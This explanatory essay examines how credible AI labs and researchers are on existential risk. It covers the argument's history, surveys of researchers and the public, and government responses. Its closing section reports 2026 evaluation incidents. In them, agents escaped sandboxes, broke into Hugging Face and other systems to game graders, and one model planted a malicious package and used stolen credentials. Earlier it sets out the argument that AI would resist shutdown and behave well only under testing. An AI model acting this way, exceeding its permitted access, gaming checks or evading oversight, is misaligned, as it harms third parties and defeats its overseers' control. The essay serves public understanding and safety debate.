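# The credibility of AI labs and researchers on existential risk

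## What is the concern, and how did it become tied to a small community?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a world in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them. Some of the best-known AI researchers consider this a serious danger, and so do the heads of several companies building advanced AI. Critics ask whether these executives mean it, given what their companies are building. Other researchers and officials think the danger is remote or imaginary. All sides use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

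The idea that AI could pose an existential risk is older than the AI labs. A few mathematicians had it first, and for about two decades before 2023 it was discussed mostly within one small community of writers, philosophers, programmers and donors. Many outsiders judged the warning by their opinion of that community.

### The argument

The usual argument has three steps. The first is that developers will at some point build systems that surpass humans in the abilities that give humans power over the world, such as planning, science and persuasion. Writers on the subject often discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but the argument requires only a system that can outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it.

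Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so developers train a system on a stand-in, such as a score or the approval of human raters. The system may learn a goal that fits the stand-in but otherwise differs from what the developers wanted. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The standard illustration, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in a 2003 paper, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The hosts of the philosophy podcast Overthink explain in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the machine bears people no ill will but uses every resource it can reach to make more paperclips, including the resources that keep people alive.

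The last step is that such a system may be hard to correct. People usually deal with a faulty machine by switching it off and repairing it. But a machine that is switched off makes no paperclips, so a system able to plan ahead has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, and both reasons would hold under almost any other goal. A system that could predict how its makers would react might also behave well while they were testing it. A large enough failure would leave nobody able to learn from it.

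Consciousness and malice play no part in any of this. A sceptic can still get off at each step: perhaps such abilities are very far away, perhaps training will produce goals that are close enough, perhaps people will notice trouble early and fix it. The steps also multiply. Someone who gives each an even chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, ends at one in eight. Someone who gives each 90 percent ends at about 73 percent, and someone who gives each 10 percent ends at one in a thousand. So two people can agree entirely on how the argument works and still hold wildly different values of p(doom). (There are other routes to catastrophe, such as a person using AI to make a biological weapon, which require no wayward goals at all.)

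### From Turing to the frontier labs

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities and eventually take control. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds an early form of the argument in a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who feared that increasingly capable machines would come to dominate their makers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than any person designs an even cleverer one. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. All three men were central figures in early computing, but none of them started a research programme on the problem.

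Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He originally wanted to build advanced AI sooner, but changed course after concluding that an unaligned system would be a disaster. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field of alignment to this work, and reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them in. His readers gathered on LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", people who want to reason better and like to follow arguments to unusual conclusions.

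Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, supplied money and staff for work on AI risk. It grew up around Oxford about 2010, and its early causes included malaria nets and deworming pills. Some of its members then reasoned that preventing extinction would protect every future generation as well as the present one, and that hardly anyone was working on AI. Most of what people now call AI safety came from these circles. The term means research and practice meant to prevent harm from AI, and here it refers mainly to severe harm from advanced systems.

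Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Many AI researchers dismissed the argument as philosophy, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures of deep learning (the method behind today's systems), all played down the danger. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, made it harder to say that no serious computer scientist was worried. He began speaking about the risk in 2013 and founded a centre at Berkeley to work on it in 2016. Some deep-learning researchers discounted him anyway because they saw him as belonging to an older school. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics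 considered the whole community "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion."

A change of vocabulary helped the field grow. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with turning the philosophers' worry into a technical agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score), supervision of work too large or difficult for people to check, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers could work on any of these without holding a view about extinction. The field still grew slowly. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a "nascent research community" that had workshops at the big machine-learning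 conferences but no conference of its own.

By then people who knew the argument well had founded three of the frontier labs, the companies that would lead the industry. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Sam Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in 2015. Dario Amodei, the lead author of "Concrete Problems", left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and is now among its harshest critics. Torres holds that Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind because they already believed superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history, and that Yudkowsky helped the company find funding. Torres also thinks profit explains perhaps half of why these labs exist. Torres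 is not the only source for the claim that the founders had absorbed the argument. Altman has openly credited Yudkowsky's influence, and a few months before OpenAI's launch he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also names the "doomer" canon as Altman's inspiration for founding the company.

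The labs cannot have invented the extinction story to advertise their products, because it was in print before any of them existed. They may have found it useful afterwards.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, sceptics on the edge of the community began to worry in earnest. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

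Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the three labs. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, "but notably not Meta", according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. In the release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued from the example of COVID-19, which few people had thought about before it arrived.

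European officials noticed the warning. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed it before the European Parliament, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In October 2024, Bengio became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for AI.

The statement is useful as evidence only because it disproved the claim that nobody within AI research was worried. Two of its signers were eminent scientists who had earlier played down the danger. It gives no probability, so a person with a p(doom) of 1 percent could sign it as honestly as a person with a p(doom) of 90 percent. It also gives no date or account of how extinction would happen, and it commits nobody to any action.

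### How the field built itself

The most detailed outside study of the community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024). Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, began it with four colleagues in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums through a grant-maker, the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved that year when his exchange collapsed. Ahmed had seen the group for years at the margins of academic events, and she and her colleagues wanted to know how it was reproducing its ideas and why those ideas were suddenly reaching newspapers and legislatures. They concluded that several overlapping circles had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

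They looked at four places where this happens, each of which reinforces the others: web forums together with career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In the study's opening illustration, a computer science student with ethical worries joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at a company building large language models, and spends evenings reading forum posts about making such models safer. Ahmed gave more detail on the Overthink podcast. The career service 80,000 Hours ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglect. It judged AI safety badly neglected and listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic among the ways to help. Members posted research on forums without peer review, and others built on it within days because everyone felt short of time. How short depended on forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The community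 also had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, so a survey about AI risk and the newspaper story about it could both come from the community.

Ahmed and colleagues see a danger in how this culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims" while its members spread through companies, universities and government. If believing in the risk is part of being a good person, doubting it becomes awkward. In the interview with Hendrix, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of teaching without asking what project it supported. Forum users, Ahmed added, had advised one another to play down links to effective altruism. Ahmed also complained that nobody asks the leading figures what the world loses if they are wrong.

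This should lower confidence in the argument somewhat, because a hundred people who read the same few books, post on the same forum and apply to the same donors do not hold a hundred independent opinions. Transformer, whose main funder is the largest donor with roots in effective altruism, reaches a similar view and warns of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations properly. Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie notes that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research too.

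There are reasons to keep the discount moderate. Closed circles are common in scholarship. The special journal issue that carried the Ahmed study, for example, collected papers critical of the AI industry that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and its contributors helped review one another's work. The community also did not entirely choose to be closed. Ahmed observed that many people joined because they wanted somewhere to discuss these questions without stigma, so ridicule from outside helped produce the insularity that outsiders now cite as a reason for distrust. The description of the community as insular was also becoming outdated by 2024. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, pointed to members in many countries and professions, including developers who stood to lose from strict regulation.

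### What "credible" can mean

Ahmed, a critic of the movement, also told the Overthink hosts that most of the people interviewed for the research were "very earnest". This is useful evidence of their sincerity because Ahmed has no wish to flatter them. The complaints about forums and funding, however, concern whether the belief is well founded. Earnest people can be mistaken, and an executive can repeat a true warning for selfish reasons. Someone who is both sincere and right may still carry on as before out of habit, ambition or a sense that nothing can be done. In ordinary speech, "credible" can mean that people are sincere, that their belief is well founded or that they act on what they say, and arguments about the labs often shift between these meanings.

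Sincerity is hard to observe directly, so people look at what a speaker gives up to back a warning. Suppose a shopkeeper on a riverside street says the river will flood tonight. Economists call this cheap talk because the shopkeeper loses nothing if the statement is false, so it proves little. If the shopkeeper then closes for two days and moves the stock upstairs, that is a costly signal, an act that someone insincere would find too expensive to imitate. A shopkeeper who expected dry weather would lose two days' takings for nothing, while one who expected a flood would save the stock. Closing the shop therefore shows what the shopkeeper believes, although the river may still not flood. If the shopkeeper sells sandbags, the spoken warning deserves even less weight than ordinary cheap talk, because fear of a flood increases sales.

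Most signatories of the 2023 statement risked little by signing, since it committed nobody to spend, delay or stop anything. Speaking up had been riskier before. A machine-learning researcher who spoke of extinction in 2014 could expect polite dismissal at best, and the statement's preamble gives the difficulty of voicing such concerns as a reason for publishing it. The Center for AI Safety wanted to make speaking easier, and it probably succeeded, with Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives among the signatories. But saying that AI might kill everyone reveals less about a person once it is easier to say.

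## How widely is the concern dismissed today?

Surveys from 2023 to 2026 suggest that most AI researchers, forecasters and Americans no longer dismiss existential risk from AI when asked about it directly. Far fewer AI researchers mention it when simply asked what worries them about AI. Both findings matter because people can dismiss a warning either by thinking it false or by agreeing that it might be true and then turning their attention to something else.

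### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has run the best-known survey of the field four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, her team looked for contact details for everyone who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and wrote to the around 20,000 people it could find. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents about $50 each. It received replies from 2,778 people, or 15 percent.

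Each respondent estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three randomly assigned wordings: one asked about future AI advances in general, one limited the period to the next 100 years, and one asked about a human failure to control advanced systems. The median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. A separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" also had a median of 5 percent. The means were higher because a minority gave large numbers. For the general wording, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 answers.

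About half of the respondents put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 5% or higher. If the numbers can be trusted, that is hard to describe as dismissal.

Several researchers have criticized the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them take the point of view of people who already fear extinction. Some require respondents to assume that a machine will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey but later regretted it, because it asks about extinction without naming any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging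 Face, ignored the invitation and noted that the venues the survey recruited from leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics point to the money AI Impacts has received from Open Philanthropy and other donors linked to effective altruism.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. None of the three extinction wordings asks respondents to assume a machine that beats humans at everything, so Dietterich's example does not apply to the headline result. Van Erven is right that the wordings name no mechanism, so nobody knows what respondents had in mind. Grace concedes this. Some respondents wrote in about disasters other than extinction, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. A newspaper that turns "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" into "wipe out humanity" therefore overstates the finding.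 On funding, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any particular donor. Grace adds that much of what the team raised for the survey went on paying respondents to reduce bias.

It is harder to tell whether the respondents represent the field. Dietterich, a sceptic, saw the questions and left, which is slight evidence that they don't. If many others did the same, the remaining sample would look more worried than the field. Grace's figures suggest that few did so at that stage. Only about 15 percent of the people who opened the survey and saw questions left without answering any, and extinction did not come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end.

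Grace also compared respondents by how much they had previously thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent called the subject a particular interest, so roughly a tenth at most could have come from the AI safety community. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey to inflate its results.

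This check deals well with the suspicion that activists swelled the numbers, but less well with the possibility that sceptics ignored the email, since 85 percent of the people invited did not reply. In the implausible extreme where all of them would have answered zero, only about 7 percent of the people Grace's team contacted would put the risk at 5 percent or more. Where the team could compare respondents with non-respondents, it found biases in both directions. Women replied less often and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. Still, generalising from 2,778 volunteers to all AI researchers requires some trust.

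There is also some doubt about what people mean by "5 percent". The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament reminded one group of respondents how rare some events are (lightning kills about one person in 300,000), then had them write the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers, even though they had had time to notice how small a probability can be. These replies make it unlikely that the typical respondent meant something negligible, but 5 percent is still not a measurement. Grace does not present it as one, and the survey papers stress that researchers' predictions shift with the framing of the question. Grace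 mainly claims that the survey disproves an old assurance that nobody who works in AI is worried, and even the absurd lower bound of 7 percent would be enough for that.

All these answers date from autumn 2023, several generations of models ago. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts still lists the results as "coming soon".

A team at University College London (UCL) asked a different question and got what looks like the opposite result. It surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and included an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and Karanam reported the results in autumn 2025 in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4 percent,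 and "alignment and control" accounted for another 4.0 percent. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities as in industry. Karanam concludes that researchers' worries are much more immediate than the headlines about extinction suggest.

The conclusion is fair but limited, because people answer an open-ended question with whatever they think of first, and many serious concerns don't come to mind that quickly. Only 1.3 percent of the answers mentioned environmental harm and 0.2 percent mentioned AI driving international conflict, but that doesn't mean AI researchers dismiss climate change or war. Only 1.4 percent said that nothing about AI worried them. The clearest sign of disbelief in the table is that 5.1 percent named hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI, which is more than named existential risk.

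The percentages in Karanam's full table add up to about 137, so the team must have given some answers more than one label. The share naming either existential risk or alignment is therefore between 4.0 and 7.4 percent. The UCL survey also had a response rate of only 4 percent, according to AI Impacts. Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a rate that low makes an unrepresentative sample more likely.

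The same people could have produced both results. Suppose someone asks 100 researchers for a probability of catastrophe, and 40 answer 1 percent, 20 answer 5 percent, 25 answer 20 percent and 15 answer 65 percent. These answers are invented to match the real survey's median of 5 percent and average of about 16 percent. If someone then asks all 100 what worries them most, three could name existential risk without anyone contradicting their earlier answer.

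The answers of most of the hundred are easy to explain. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe at some unknown date may be nearly certain that fraud and fake news will get worse this year, and may name those. The answers of the top 15 are harder to explain, since they consider catastrophe more likely than not. If three of them name existential risk and four name alignment and control, the other eight name something else. Some of the eight might write "malicious use" because they expect the catastrophe to begin that way. AI Impacts may also have reached too many worried people, or UCL too few. The 5 percent median and the 3 percent share are therefore easy to reconcile, but the very high estimates in the 2023 survey fit the UCL answers less well.

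### Forecasters and safety specialists

People who publish machine learning papers are not necessarily good at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

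The institute avoided the vagueness that bothered van Erven, at least about the outcome. It defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. It then asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe of that size would be in two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

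| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who thought the two worlds equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would estimate a 6 percent risk by 2100. This is close to the AI researchers' median, but the two figures measure different things. The panel's figure includes a disaster that kills an eighth of humanity, even if the survivors rebuild everything. It leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies, which the AI Impacts figure includes.

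In the table, the risk over the century is about five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, so two experts who agree about what powerful AI would do can still give very different estimates if one expects it much later. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how a disaster would unfold. Several forecasters expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of the world's population.

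The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI in the rapid world, and about 30 percent in the slow world. These shares are partly a result of how the risk was counted, since some forecasters argued that AI will be involved in almost every other route to disaster and included those routes in AI's share.

People who work on existential risk for a living give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent and the range was 5 to 95 percent. The lowest answer was the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

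This is roughly what one would expect, since people who think the danger is tiny usually work on something else and are not invited to summits about it. The organisers acknowledged that their sample leaned towards concern. The 25 percent figure describes what the leading members of one community believe, and quoting it as the opinion of "AI experts" is a misuse.

### The public

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival in September 2026, when the subject was getting unusually heavy publicity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had written a warning about extinction that drew more than 150 million views, and Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

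Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, for a total of 63 percent. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, 64 percent told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

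Such majorities are too large to blame on one odd question, but they are hard to interpret because respondents chose among adjectives. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey in May and June asked for probabilities instead. Members of the public gave a 35 percent probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. So ordinary people seem more frightened than experts when they choose among words, but less frightened when they give a probability. The two groups of ordinary people answered months apart, and Public First set no deadline for humanity's destruction. Even so, "moderate risk" should not be read as anything like 20 or 30 percent, since some respondents may mean only that the idea is not silly.

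The share of people who agree also varies with the setting. Kestin and Soares collected three results for the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. In March 2026, at a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 93 percent agreed before anyone had spoken and 96 percent agreed afterwards.

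Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of the book, spoke at that event to an audience that had chosen to come. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a conversation in which Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to Soares, and audience questions. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The group of experts is too small to prove anything, but the pattern suggests that much public opinion on extinction is new and not firmly held. A persuasive sceptic could presumably move it the other way, but nobody tested this.

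Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives, despite three years of progress in AI and many warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives in September 2026. The gap between the two parties' voters was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70 percent of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of those who voted for Donald Trump.

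People can agree that a danger exists and still rank it below others. Quinnipiac's pollsters came closest to testing this when they asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose the agents. The existential-risk argument mostly concerns autonomous agents, so the 52 percent rank its main concern below the more familiar danger of human misuse. They are not all dismissing extinction, however, because a person who uses AI to build a weapon could also cause a catastrophe.

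Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 33 percent and the UCL researchers' 3 percent for worry about rogue AI must come from the question format, since Quinnipiac gave respondents two options and the UCL researchers let them write their own answers. If Americans were asked to name their biggest worry about AI, far fewer than a third would probably mention autonomous agents. None of these polls included that question, and none had respondents rank extinction against rent, health care or crime, which is the comparison a politician would care about.

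About half of the Politico sample believed that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone mean it, while 26 percent thought such statements were marketing. Yet 74 percent of the Quinnipiac sample had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans seem able to accept that an executive is sincerely afraid and still not want that executive in charge of the problem. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent also said that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

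### Governments

Governments do not answer surveys, so their views have to be inferred from documents and remarks. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and some thirty governments support, assesses the evidence. Its 2026 edition includes loss of control among the risks of advanced AI and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The European Commission called for global rules in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Some members of the US Congress also proposed limits that week.

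US government leaders responded very differently. When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." His worry was that China might win the race. Three days later, he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unspecified "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would catch up, and preferred to let the companies lead in making AI safer.

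Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected Coxon's warning at a defence industry conference. He described a "doom loop" in which people talk themselves from lost jobs to the end of humanity, and attributed it to a general fear of change. He said the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could deal with the harms. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael leads the Pentagon's effort to spread AI through the armed forces. He also helped lead negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models, which ended with the Pentagon declaring the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic suing. An official in that position has reasons to play down a warning from Anthropic's staff, just as a lab has reasons to play up the power of its products, but these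 motives don't show whether either is right.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, left open whether the danger was real, which Trump and Michael disputed. He instead criticised the lab chiefs' conduct, because they were asking others to authorise what they could do alone. Replying to Altman and Amodei, he wrote that he could not see what they saw in their labs. He said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, and that they should "stop pretending" that they needed permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since the companies faced large legal liabilities if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

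Sacks's point about what outsiders can see has some force, because officials without access to unreleased models have to rely on people whose sincerity is in question. But not everyone with government experience shared the administration's view. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Several researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also backed Coxon. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

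The administration did see risks in advanced AI. On 12 June 2026, three months before the remarks about negative forces, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions the directive because its panel had just finished estimating when a major government would restrict a model's release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The directive did not count because the models were already out. An export control is consistent with fear of what rivals might do with a powerful tool, and a government can have that fear while still regarding a machine escaping human control as fiction.

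### Where dismissal persists

Outright disbelief in the danger is now easiest to find at the top of the US government and among its supporters. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September 2026, 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The question covered every kind of AI risk, so the scepticism extends beyond extinction. Even so, most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, which puts them closer to Harris voters than to the president. Among the public as a whole, 11 percent told Quinnipiac they were not concerned at all about a threat to human survival, and 14 percent said they were not so concerned.

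Disbelievers are harder to count among AI researchers. The 2023 median implies that up to half of Grace's respondents gave less than 5 percent, and someone who answers 1 percent may mean to dismiss the risk politely. Some of the most hostile critics never answered the survey. They often object to the attention the subject gets. Van Erven calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems, and the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that some in the AI community feel the same.

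A version of this complaint also appears in the press. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, contrasts the technology industry's "imaginary doomsday scenarios" with a real crisis between two nuclear powers in which AI played a part. The article appeared in The Intercept on 28 September, the same month as the polls in which most Americans said that AI might threaten humanity. Biddle plainly believes that AI could help cause a catastrophe, but he dismisses the kind that the labs warn about.

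## What do the sceptics object to, and how are they answered?

Some sceptics think the danger is unproven or improbable. Others complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, serves the labs' interests or spreads an ideology. Those complaints could all be correct even if AI were on course to kill everyone, so they need a different kind of answer.

### The scenarios are speculative

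Some sceptics object that forecasts of human extinction deserve suspicion because no experiment can test them and no evidence can contradict them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues make a careful version of this objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema magazine, 2023). All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They accept that a superintelligent machine could in principle kill everyone, but doubt that anyone has described a realistic way for it to happen.

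Species have wiped out other species by competing for resources, hunting them and altering their environment. Richards and colleagues think AI cannot currently do any of these, because it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would therefore have good reason to keep people alive until machines ran every mine, factory and power station. Before then, society would have to pass "checkpoints" such as full automation of the economy or autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. People could see the danger growing at each one and step in.

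This is better than calling the idea science fiction, because its authors name events that would make them take the risk more seriously. Believers have also made claims that people can check long before any catastrophe. If their argument is right, systems trained to score well should sometimes raise their scores in ways their makers never intended, and should gather access and resources in the process. Several accidents in 2026 bear on both claims.

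OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several models could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) got stuck on these, found flaws in a shared server, turned it into a message board and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions. Most of the agents already had the answers, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that.

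After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

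Security specialists recognised much of this. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said of the OpenAI agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward thought the agent had cheated but had not gone rogue. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the year's cases had "generally been security incidents". Dinaburg declined to predict the future, but thought better security practice was a more achievable starting point than alignment.

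*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against calling the OpenAI breach misalignment. It blames ordinary management failures, and the dates support that explanation. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm went off, and staff said there was no need to stop. On 5 July, the company learned that agents had gained administrator access to the shared server. It applied partial fixes and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were inside Hugging Face within a week. OpenAI found one last version of the model still running on 29 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the company's technical report.

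OpenAI accepts much of this criticism, but it also describes the agents' actions as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". Both accounts can be true. If a warehouse owner leaves the door unlocked and an employee takes the stock, the owner was careless and the employee still stole it. Woodward describes an agent that cheated to do what it was asked, which is close to what alignment researchers have long feared. The machine in their paperclip thought experiment also does harm by pursuing its assigned goal, without rebelling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways.

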